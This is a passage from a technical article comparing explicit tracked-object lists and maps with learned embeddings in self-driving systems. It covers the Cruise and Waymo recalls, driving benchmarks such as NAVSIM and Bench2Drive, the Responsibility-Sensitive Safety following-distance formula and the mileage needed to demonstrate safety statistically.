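This experiment supports extending the tracked-object list at least as much as it supports using embeddings. The software converted Gemini's replies into a fixed set of permitted answers before passing them on, so a person could read each one as an extra column. A general-purpose model filled in these columns without any training on driving data, which makes columns much easier to add, though the designers still had to choose the questions.

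Such a model is slow, but Luo and colleagues found some benefit even when its answers were two seconds old. An answer about a vehicle's type won't go out of date that quickly, but one about a pedestrian's intention can.

Compact inputs also remain common in research on larger models. The model in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) takes the road graph, traffic-light states and the past paths of road users as input, much as Wayformer does.

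### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

Two recalls involved vehicles that the software detected but whose motion it predicted wrongly because two bodies were joined together.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 16 km/h, according to The Robot Report. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the sequence:

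- The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, and the software perceived both sections.
- As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one.
- The bus slowed down soon afterwards.
- The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.
- The car began braking too late.

According to Cruise, the software had recognised both sections of the bending vehicle, so the error didn't come from drawing one rigid box around it. The error was nearly the reverse of the one with the pedestrian behind the van, which came from dropping a hidden object too soon. Here the software kept predicting that the hidden section was moving after the real one had slowed. All trackers that use prediction to keep track of hidden objects run some risk of this.

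Such an error grows quickly. If a bus brakes at 3 m/s², its rear is 1.5 metres closer after one second than a steady-speed forecast would place it, and 6 metres closer after two. The rear section was in full view, so the forecast should have used its measured motion instead of the guess about the front. Its brake lights might also have given an earlier warning, though Cruise's account does not mention them.

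Waymo's 2024 recall involved a towed pickup truck that did not stay in line behind the tow truck. On 11 December 2023, the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane in Phoenix, towing the pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, which kept the pickup at an angle and partly in the next lane. A Waymo in that lane approached from behind, and its front left corner touched the pickup. Because the tow truck did not stop, a second Waymo could hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

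Waymo wrote that its software might have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup stayed at an angle and did not track behind the tow truck. The company did not explain how the software represented the two vehicles. The software may have used a single rigid box and predicted that it would move in the direction it was facing, or used two boxes and predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear. Either method works for most vehicles but would have failed here.

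A tracked-object list usually describes each object's motion separately and has no field for a joint or a tow bar. Engineers have to add assumptions about how connected vehicles move, and in Cruise's case such an assumption overrode what the sensors detected. Weng and colleagues' simple filter, which assumes only that a box will keep moving as it has been, would probably have predicted the pickup's path better. It would have reacted slightly late to the slowing bus. These two cases are therefore stronger evidence of bad assumptions in the software that used the list than of information missing from it.

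### Why engineers keep the list

A tracked-object list is compact. In MoST, the boxes of 128 road users over eleven frames take fewer than 10,000 numbers, while the image features attached to the lidar points take about 17 million before the network condenses them into tokens. Tracking also needs little computing power. Weng and colleagues' tracker processed 207 frames per second without a graphics processor.

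The list is also easy to edit. To test whether a car would stop for a faster pedestrian, an engineer can change the pedestrian's speed in a recorded scene from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second. Five speeds and ten starting positions give 50 test scenes from one recording. Mu and colleagues also relied on this ease of editing, since they only had to delete entries to test the effect of missing boxes. *SceneStreamer* (2025) describes software that generates whole traffic scenes in this form. The software represents each road user by type, size, position, heading and velocity, and predicts its next acceleration and rate of turning.

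Embeddings make such edits harder. If an engineer moves a pedestrian's box but leaves the embedding unchanged, the planner receives the new position with features from the old position, perhaps including the shadow of a van that is no longer beside the pedestrian. Generating a consistent embedding requires new camera and lidar data for the edited scene. This matters for Waymo's deployed system, which uses both tracked objects and embeddings.

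*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) largely accepts that modular systems are easier to upgrade and debug, but points out that existing ones still lack a practical way to stop errors building up from stage to stage while running in real time.

A readable list helps after a crash, and explicit safety checks need one too. Cruise could tell the regulator which parts of the bus its software had perceived, what it had assumed about the hidden section and why the car had braked late. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision. Engineers can also change one entry in such a log, for example to make the hidden section slow down, and rerun the planner to see whether the car would have stopped. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* describes such what-if tests as difficult with networks that detect, track and predict in one step, because these networks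 represent an object's possible classes only implicitly.

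## Driving benchmarks with and without explicit inputs

A readable object list makes a planner easier to test and debug, but engineers might give up the list if a planner drove clearly better without it. Research benchmarks offer the most direct public comparison, because some planners receive the true map and the true position of every object, while others get only camera images. On NAVSIM, a widely used test of four-second plans, the best camera-only planner now scores within a point of one given true inputs. On Bench2Drive, where the car has to complete whole routes, planners given true inputs still do much better.

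Real object lists and maps contain errors, so a planner with true inputs marks the most that explicit representations could offer.

### A centreline planner on nuPlan

nuPlan leaves perception out of the test. Its simulator gives every planner the true objects and an HD map, as *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind the newer benchmark, points out. Each closed-loop test lasts 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react using a simple car-following formula. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety, rule compliance and comfort.

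In 2023 a mostly hand-written planner won the nuPlan competition. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it around the centreline, which runs down the middle of the lanes along the route. The rule-based part, PDM-Closed, picks a centreline, forecasts the surrounding traffic, generates several trajectories, simulates each one and chooses the best-scoring one (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024). The winning version added a small network that adjusted only the later part of the path.

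Dauner and colleagues also tried an open-loop task, predicting where the human driver went. Their best results came from a network that received only the centreline, with no other map data and no information about other road users. A planner could evidently do well on that task without detecting pedestrians.

Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives scores for DriveRL, a network that learned to drive in simulation. On 1,118 common scenarios with reactive traffic, DriveRL scored 94.3 and PDM-Closed 92.1. On a harder set with replayed traffic, the scores were 90.0 and 65.1. DriveRL reads tracked objects and a map, as PDM-Closed does, so its lead is evidence against hand-written planning but not against explicit inputs.

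### Good scores without cameras on nuScenes

Researchers first compared sensor-based planners with an open-loop test on nuScenes, which measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's over the next three seconds. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes how two small networks undermined this test. AD-MLP (2023) had no camera input and used the car's own motion, its recent path and the route command. A 2024 follow-up did surprisingly well without even the recent path.

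*DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists an average error of 0.29 metres for AD-MLP, 0.76 metres for the camera-based planner UniAD, and 0.33 metres for the best camera-based planners in its comparison. About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, so a network can get close to the human path by continuing as before. AD-MLP completed none of Bench2Drive's 220 closed-loop routes without an infraction.

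This warning now applies mostly to older benchmarks, because researchers designed the newer ones to prevent the shortcut. On NAVSIM, a similar network given only the car's own motion and the route command scores 66.4, far below camera-based planners.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM doesn't need to simulate camera images because the planner plans only once per scene. The planner receives recorded images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It may also use lidar and 1.5 seconds of history. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then follows this path while other road users repeat their recorded movements, without reacting to the car.

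On the unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100. The designers removed scenes where this method scored above 80, because they were too easy, and scenes where the human driver's own path scored below 80, because they often had labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed car scored 22 and the human driver 95. The standard test set has about 12,000 of these scenes.

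The score for one scene is:

Score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

The five terms run from 0 to 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface marked in the map, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by a safe distance that PDM-Closed works out for the same scene. It cannot exceed 1.
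- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at the same speed and heading, would soon hit another vehicle.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

Take the junction from the earlier example, with a cyclist about to swerve around a parked van. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PDM-Closed can safely cover 30 metres in four seconds. A plan that slows down and follows the cyclist for 24 metres has an EP of 24/30 = 0.8. If nothing else goes wrong, its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.92. Other plans for the same scene would compare as follows:

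| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist for 24 m | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Overtake with an oncoming car too close, covering 36 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Follow the cyclist but clip a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Hit the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Papers usually multiply the average over all scenes by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting the dataset averages of the five terms into the formula does not reliably give the right total.

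Four of the five terms depend on explicit representations. NC and TTC use boxes, and DAC and EP use a map. The command to turn left also comes from the lane graph. A planner can therefore drive without a map or an object list, but its score still depends on both.

### DriveZero and its teacher

Xiaomi's DriveZero has the strongest camera-only result on NAVSIM among the planners compared here. The team first trained a teacher, DriveRL, by reinforcement learning. DriveRL receives the true state of up to 96 road users, up to 256 pieces of the map, and the traffic lights. Its training ran in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once and took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Training on that scale depends on simulating boxes instead of pixels, the advantage that Dolgov described at Waymo.

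The student, DriveZero, gets the car's own motion, the route command and images from four cameras. For each recorded scene, the team ran the teacher on the true objects and map, and trained the student to produce the same path from the images. The student proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of the network predicts how each would do on the terms of the NAVSIM score. The car follows the path with the best predicted results.

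| Planner | Input while driving | Score | NC | DAC | TTC | EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL (teacher) | True objects and map | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 |
| DriveZero | Cameras | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| DriveZero with added simulation data | Cameras | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| Human driver | Own eyes | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

DriveZero and the human driver have the same total score but lost points in different ways. The human lost points almost entirely on progress. DriveZero gained about 2.3 points on the human by driving further in its four seconds, but lost a similar amount by hitting things, leaving the road and keeping too small a safety margin. Its NC of 99.0 means it caused a collision in 1% to 2% of scenes.

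The human driver has a perfect safety record because the designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80. A collision, a departure from the road or a TTC failure would each bring the score below that threshold. A model therefore beats the human on NAVSIM mostly by covering more distance.

DriveZero's total is within a point of its teacher's, but the teacher's NC is 0.2 points short of perfect, while DriveZero's is 1.0 short, or 0.8 with the added data. DriveZero also fails the TTC check about three to four times as often. Working from cameras is still less safe here, though DriveZero's greater progress offsets much of the difference in the total.

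More data seems to narrow the gap. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes halved the difference in total score. On NAVSIM v2, a harder version that also tests planners on synthetic images from nearby positions, the student with added data scored 57.1 and the teacher 55.6. Their collision scores in the synthetic scenes were about equal, at 94.6 and 94.4. Part of the student's lead came from comfort, where the teacher did badly.

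DriveZero drives without a map or an object list, but its training still relies on both. The teacher learned from explicit states, and the targets for choosing among the 64 paths also come from boxes and maps. The image encoder instead learned to reproduce the features of four general-purpose vision models, without any labelled objects or lanes.

It is hard to tell how much the teacher contributed. In a test with a smaller encoder, the student scored 93.9 when it learned from human paths and 93.6 when it learned from the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when training also included the teacher's paths for other routes through the same scenes, which a recording of one human drive cannot supply. These tests changed the training paths, so they don't measure how much the scoring targets contributed.

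On real roads, Xiaomi used the teacher's design instead of the camera-only student's. *DriveZero* describes a small fleet in which DriveRL received road users and lanes from object detection and online mapping. The team mixed real perception outputs into DriveRL's training to prepare it for imperfect inputs. The paper's road evidence is a demonstration in dense city traffic, without failure rates.

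DriveZero also did much less well in closed-loop tests, where its driving affects what happens next. On HUGSIM, a simulator for such tests that builds realistic camera images from recorded scenes, the version with added data scored 46.6 out of 100 and completed 54.5% of the route on average. That score was still the best in the comparison, and the model had not been trained on HUGSIM.

### Whole routes on Bench2Drive

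Bench2Drive uses CARLA, a simulator based on a game engine, so it can produce a new camera image after every action. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, give the two main measures. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without breaking any rule. The driving score is an average over routes:

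Driving score = average of (share of route completed × penalty factor for each infraction)

If a car completes 80% of a route and commits one infraction with a factor of 0.6, the route scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48 out of 100. A car that drives dangerously can therefore still score almost half the points, so it is useful to look at the success rate as well.

Löwens and colleagues list results for planners with and without access to the simulator's true state:

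| Planner | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD's expert | True state | 97.0 | 92.3% |
| Think2Drive | True state | 91.9 | 85.4% |
| SimLingo | Cameras | 85.9 | 66.8% |
| DriveSuprim | Cameras | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 45.8 | 16.4% |

The best camera-based planner in this list fails on a third of the routes, about four times as often as the best planner with true inputs. Some of that gap is unrelated to how a system represents the scene. A planner with access to the true state may know about a pedestrian behind a van before any sensor could detect them, and a modular car with a tracked-object list would not have that advantage either. The planners also differ in design and training. Still, the figures show that uncertainty about the current scene hurts performance far more on Bench2Drive than on NAVSIM.

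### Driving on memories of earlier trips

A planner can score well on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues started with DrivoR, a camera-based planner that condenses its images into 64 learned vectors. They stored these vectors from the training drives, along with where each set was recorded. In the test, they switched off the cameras and gave the planner up to ten stored sets recorded within 20 metres of the car's position, each from a different drive.

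These memories can hold the road layout and perhaps how busy a place usually is. They contain nothing about the cars, pedestrians or signal colours in the scene under test. The planner still knew the car's own motion and the route command. Löwens and colleagues also tried an HD map in place of the memories, and a version that combined memories with working cameras:

| Input besides the car's own motion and the command | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
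|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| HD map | 86.6 | 40.8 | Not tested |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Cameras and memories | 93.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 |

On NAVSIM v1, removing all current traffic information lowered the score by 2.6 points, mostly through reduced progress. One stored memory was enough to reach 89.8. Collisions rose only slightly, with NC falling from 99.0 to 98.3, because the planner drove more slowly where traffic was likely, which left fewer chances to hit anything within four seconds.

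The planner can also infer part of the answer from the car's own motion. If the human driver had begun braking for a red light, the car is already slowing down when the scene starts. This motion and the crosswalk ahead, which the memory supplies, are enough to plan a stop without any information about the light. NAVSIM v2 has the same weakness, since each of its plans also starts from a sensible speed and position.

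Bench2Drive starts every route with the car standing still, so the planner gets no such hint. With memories alone, it finished 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes where a car joins the motorway ahead, because the planner had learned to slow down there every time. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its driving score was 28.2 with memories alone and 64.5 with cameras. The gap was much smaller on routes where the main task was merging or changing lanes, with scores of 43.2 and 54.6 respectively.

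Bench2Drive and NAVSIM differ in many ways. Another simulator, RealEngine, helps to separate these differences because it rebuilds NAVSIM scenes and can run them in open or closed loop. In open-loop tests on 14 scenes, the planner scored 87.1 with memories and 86.6 with cameras. In closed loop, still over a short distance, it scored 72.3 with memories and 88.2 with cameras. When RealEngine inserted extra road users, the scores fell to 28.1 with memories and 53.8 with cameras. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the explanation that NAVSIM rarely requires a planner to react to current traffic.

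Long routes alone don't solve this problem. On a set of HUGSIM scenes, some lasting almost a minute, the planner scored 32.2 with memories as input and 36.4 with cameras. Most of the roads in these scenes are nearly straight, and the planner has little to react to.

A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a camera-based planner responds to traffic, though these results don't show that such planners ignore it. Only 4.7 points separate the planner with memories from DriveZero's teacher, which has perfect knowledge of the scene, and every strong camera-based planner has to score within that range.

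Löwens and colleagues also checked whether the camera-based DrivoR had memorised the test streets, as online mapping networks had. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there, its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorised streets probably don't explain its results. It seems to work out the road layout from its cameras during the test.

The memories beat the HD map by 4.5 points on NAVSIM v1, which seems to support learned representations, although the comparison isn't quite fair to the map. DrivoR's planner was already trained to use the memories' format, while the map needed a different encoder. Memories can also record where traffic tends to build up, which an ordinary HD map doesn't.

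### Higher scores without better driving

Developers now train planners directly on the NAVSIM score, so anything the formula leaves out can get worse while the score improves. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with driving direction, which has no weight in the first version of the score. The researchers constructed 42 pairs of plans that were alike in every scored respect, but one plan in each pair went the wrong way along a lane for 8.8 metres on average. The scores differed by about 0.002 points out of 100.

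Real planners show a milder form of the problem. After reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score, the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7%. Its planned paths also became much less smooth, which hardly affected the comfort term because the simulated controller smooths the path before the program scores it. Another planner, NoRD, improved in both score and direction compliance, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

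NAVSIM v2 closes this gap by giving a direction score of zero to any plan that travels more than 6 metres the wrong way (*FPD-Drive*, 2026). The map already contained the lane directions, but the designers of the first version had not given them any weight.

DriveZero chooses its path by predicting the terms of the same score used to test it. This is a reasonable way to use explicit knowledge in training, but it makes the score a less independent measure of driving. Zhu and colleagues also found that gains from this kind of training can reverse in closed-loop simulation when the car follows its planned path differently.

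### Removing detection, tracking and mapping

To test whether end-to-end planners need their internal detection, tracking and mapping tasks, researchers have removed the tasks' outputs or changed how the planner uses them, and the results seem to conflict.

UniAD runs perception, prediction and planning in sequence. PARA-Drive runs the same kinds of task in parallel, so its planner runs without finished boxes or lanes. PARA-Drive scored 84.0 on NAVSIM and UniAD scored 83.4, which suggests that the planner doesn't need those finished outputs. However, both networks were trained on the perception tasks, so the comparison shows only that the order of the tasks matters little.

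Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, hid individual outputs from the planner in UniV2X, an end-to-end system that also receives data from outside the car. They measured the results in an open-loop test:

| Output hidden from the planner | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 m | 0.34% | 0.74% |
| Tracking | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.89% |
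| Map | 3.46 m | 0.44% | 0.74% |
| Motion forecasts | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.94% |

None of the outputs matters for distance from the human path, but hiding the tracks or the forecasts more than doubles the collision rate. Yin and colleagues describe the losses as marginal, and the number of collisions is small. The rates at each time step are multiples of about 0.15%, which suggests a test set of roughly 700 samples. If so, the increase is from two or three collisions to about five.

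MAP, Yin and colleagues' own system, feeds map features directly to the planner and leaves out tracking, forecasting and occupancy. It stayed closer to the human path than UniV2X, at a distance of 2.48 metres, but had a higher collision rate, at 0.94%. In a smaller test, adding the map features cut the off-road rate from 1.13% to 0.45% but raised the collision rate from 1.35% to 2.48%. Yin and colleagues attribute the collisions to the missing modules. That could explain the difference from UniV2X, but not the rise in the smaller test, where both versions lacked those modules and the rise may be due to chance.

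Zhang and colleagues removed sources of information from their planner, VeteranAD, and tested it on NAVSIM. It scored 90.2 with all sources, 89.4 without object features, 89.1 without the top-down grid and 89.7 without direct access to image features. The losses are small partly because the sources overlap. VeteranAD computes its grid from the images and its object features from the grid, so much of the information in the object features is still available from the other two sources.

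Su and colleagues tested whether better perception improves planning. They gave their network the true distance of every image patch. Its detection score on nuScenes rose from 34.8 to 42.3, but its collision rate fell only from 0.15% to 0.13%. They also quadrupled the depth of the part of the network that relates objects, lanes and the planned path. On a small set of Bench2Drive routes, the driving score rose from 51.1 to 66.5, while the general detection and mapping scores fell slightly.

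Perception may still have mattered. When Su and colleagues counted only objects and lanes within 5 metres of the car's future path, the deeper network detected them better, scoring 55.1 instead of 48.6. The network seems to have become more accurate where accuracy affected the driving, as Jain and colleagues expected of end-to-end training.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers removed different things and measured the effect differently. Hiding an output does little harm if the same information survives in other features. Removing the task from training is more drastic, because the network may then never learn the features behind it. DriveZero worked without detection or mapping tasks, but its teacher and scoring targets supplied similar knowledge. Distance from the human path barely reflects the few moments when another road user matters, and the experiment with memories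 showed that NAVSIM contains few such moments.

### Testing each representation

The benchmarks show only that a planner with working cameras can plan the next few seconds without a stored HD map. In experiments by Löwens and colleagues, stored knowledge of a place added nothing on NAVSIM v1 and about two points on Bench2Drive. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers only 40 metres in four seconds. A map helps more when the car has to choose a lane well before a junction, and in NAVSIM the route command already contains part of that choice. The benchmarks also give their map-based planners a correct map, so they don't measure the harm a stale one can do.

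NAVSIM can't show whether a planner copes with objects outside the taxonomy, because it counts collisions only with labelled objects. If an unlabelled chain hangs across the lane, a plan can get full marks for driving through it but loses progress points for stopping. The designers would also have filtered out the scene as a labelling error, because a human driver who stopped for the chain would usually cover less than half of PDM-Closed's distance and score below 80.

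The evidence on the tracked-object list is mixed. DriveZero shows that a camera-only planner can come close to one given perfect objects, and that more training data narrows the gap, but Bench2Drive shows that the gap can still be large in closed loop. Neither comparison includes the list a real car would have, which would miss some pedestrians and get some speeds wrong. The MoST experiment changed only the predictor's inputs, but it measured forecasts rather than planning. A similar test for planning would give one planner detected objects, learned embeddings or both, train each version on the same data, and run them all in closed loop with road users they must react to.

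Even that test would be weak evidence about driverless safety unless it were enormous. The NAVSIM test set has 12,146 scenes of four seconds each, or about 13.5 hours of driving. Mobileye's target for driving without supervision is one failure in 10 million hours.

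## Showing that the car is safe

A test set with 13.5 hours of driving can't show that a car is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver. Companies mainly offer two stronger kinds of evidence. Software in the car can check every planned movement against the objects around it, or the company can count crashes over millions of miles. The check needs an explicit list of objects, but a company can count crashes however the car's network represents the scene.

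### A safe following distance

Mobileye's rules for such checks are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from five common-sense principles, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited, and turns them into formulas. The simplest formula is for not hitting the car in front.

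The formula assumes a bad but plausible case. The lead car suddenly brakes hard. The following car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes less hard than the lead car. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still lets both cars stop without touching:

safe distance = v_own × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_own + a × t)² / (2 × b_own) − v_lead² / (2 × b_lead)

- v_own and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars.
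- t is the following car's response time.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b_own is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_lead is the hardest braking it expects from the lead car.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h), when the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres before braking, reaching 16 m/s, and needs another 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The lead car stops within 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres, or about 1.7 seconds of driving at 15 m/s.

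A runtime check based on this rule would repeat four steps many times a second:

1. It uses the lanes to work out how far each object in the tracked-object list is ahead of the car and how far to the side. Measuring along the lane gives "ahead" a clear meaning on a bend.
2. It calculates a safe distance for each object separately.
3. If any gap is too small, the car has the response time to react and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not move off.
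4. It applies the strictest of these limits and rejects any trajectory that breaks it.

Like Autoware's rule checks, the RSS check works with a hand-written or a learned planner. It could even cover Elluswamy's example of a Tesla briefly using the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. For two cars approaching each other, RSS requires enough room for both to stop, with the car on the wrong side braking harder. If both drive at 15 m/s and the oncoming car brakes at only 3 m/s², they need 39.75 + 50.4 ≈ 90 metres between them. A learned planner could decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding, and the check would block the manoeuvre if an oncoming car was closer than that.

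### What the proof leaves out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof. The software used for the proof also converts the model into Python code, so engineers can test the rule in simulation and trace any counterexample back to the model.

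The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the following car allowed for a lead car that could stop instantly, it would have to stay 39.75 metres behind, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. If rain reduced both cars' braking by a quarter, the safe distance would rise from 25.7 to 31.7 metres, so the check also needs information about the road surface, which the object list doesn't include. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. A regulator could calculate, for example, that assuming lead braking of 10 m/s² instead of 8 adds 2.8 metres to every such gap.

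The proof also depends on the object list being correct. Suppose the tracker reports a speed of 15 m/s for a lead car that is travelling at 12 m/s. At its true speed, the lead car needs only 9 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 30.8 metres. But the check uses the reported speed and would approve the plan at a gap of 27 metres. If the lead car then braked as hard as the rule allows for, the following car would hit it at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h), even if the tracker corrected the speed at once and the following car responded exactly as the rule requires.

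An error of 3 m/s is plausible for a new track, since a speed estimated from only two detections is typically off by 1.4 m/s. Underestimating the speed of the car ahead causes needless braking. For example, if a tracker started every new track at zero speed, the check would require a gap of 39.75 metres behind a car that is moving normally.

Engineers can allow for known uncertainty. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rule, cites a later version called PURSS that takes perceptual uncertainty into account. One simple way to do this is to assume that the car ahead is moving slower than estimated by twice the typical error. With a typical error of 1.5 m/s, the self-driving car would always leave 30.8 metres instead of 25.7. This works only if the tracker reports its uncertainty, and many trackers don't.

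No margin helps if an object is missing from the list, because the rule can't calculate the gap to it. If the detector misses a chain across the lane, the check will approve driving through it. The rule also has no gap to measure when the danger is floodwater or a lane closed by a row of cones.

Mobileye proposes testing perception separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death in a billion hours of driving. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could be enough to show that two independent perception systems meet their share of that target, because both would have to miss the same object for the car to miss it. The argument fails if the two systems tend to miss the same things, as with the earlier example of a camera and a radar.

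A check used in a deployed car may also be harder to verify than RSS. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as an "AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A proof about a short formula like those in RSS would not carry over to the learned parts. Waymo's posts don't give figures for how often the layer has stopped a trajectory, or how often it failed to stop one it should have.

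### Editing scenes and reading logs

Explicit states also make test scenes easy to edit. An engineer can vary the lead car's speed and the gap, then use the RSS formula to find the scenes in which the self-driving car started at a safe distance and so should never crash.

When Waymo generates camera and lidar data for an edited scene, engineers specify the road users and traffic lights explicitly and describe the weather and time of day in text.

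Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes, which are too rare to learn much from on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo's sensors hadn't recorded these crashes, so the reconstructions had to start from explicit facts such as positions and speeds. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The second result is a better test of driving skill, because software that doesn't speed or drive drunk removes the cause of many of the crashes behind the first.

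Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the driving software and wrong for the next. Suppose a new version starts creeping forward at junctions, and this confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers were modelled without examples of this behaviour, they may drive on as usual, and the simulator will miss the crashes that the creeping causes. Explicit states make a scene easy to edit but don't solve this problem, because someone still has to model how people will react.

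After a crash, investigators can use an explicit log to narrow down the fault. Suppose the car hits the lead car after following it at 27 metres. If the logged speed of the lead car is 15 m/s but the recorded lidar data shows it was 12, the tracker was wrong. If the logged speed was already 12 m/s, the check was at fault, because it should have rejected the plan. Investigators of the Tempe crash relied on such a log.

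Regulators ask similar questions before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened the petition on 9 October and must decide whether to grant it. If the allegation is right, the software might have missed the sign, failed to recognise that the zone was active, or detected both and still driven too fast. In a modular system, engineers could look up the speed limit the planner received, but in a single network they would have to find out what the network had detected and whether that affected its speed.

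### Objects shown for inspection

Tesla replies that an end-to-end network can also output objects, as its own does, so a company can inspect the scene without making the planner depend on a hand-designed list.

However, the planner may have used something other than what these outputs show. In the studies described earlier, some driving models' plans didn't follow their written reasoning, and SparseDrive's path sometimes depended heavily on irrelevant objects. Neither study tested Tesla's network, so they don't show how often its outputs would mislead an engineer.

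The same objection applies to Waymo's design, because its decoder can base a decision on an embedding. To find out what affected a decision, engineers have to change or remove one piece of information and rerun the planner, as Guo and colleagues did with SparseDrive.

The objection matters much less for a runtime check. If the network plans to drive into a pedestrian and the object list has the pedestrian in the right place, the check can reject the plan even if the planner didn't use the list. An end-to-end car could therefore have an RSS check on its side outputs, as long as it produced them in time. If the check had to wait the 220 milliseconds that Tesla's 3D reconstruction takes, the response time in the earlier example would rise from 0.5 to 0.72 seconds and the safe distance from 25.7 to 31.0 metres. A simpler list of boxes might take less time to produce.

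An error is more serious when it appears in both the plan and the list. If the network missed a pedestrian, a check on its side outputs would miss the pedestrian too, and so would Waymo's layer if it relied on the encoder's objects. A second perception system with different sensors or training would give more protection than a more readable output from the same network.

### How many miles without a death?

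Counting crashes avoids these questions about what the software used, but it takes a great deal of driving. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the American death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 91 million miles. Driving 91 million miles without a death would not show that a robotaxi company's cars are at least as safe as human drivers, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of getting that far without one.

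Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculate how far is enough. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, that chance must be at most 5% for cars with the human death rate:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

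For F = 1.10 / 100,000,000, n is about 272 million miles. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, a fleet needs to cover roughly three times the average distance human drivers cover between deaths. The target also rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would require about 303 million miles.

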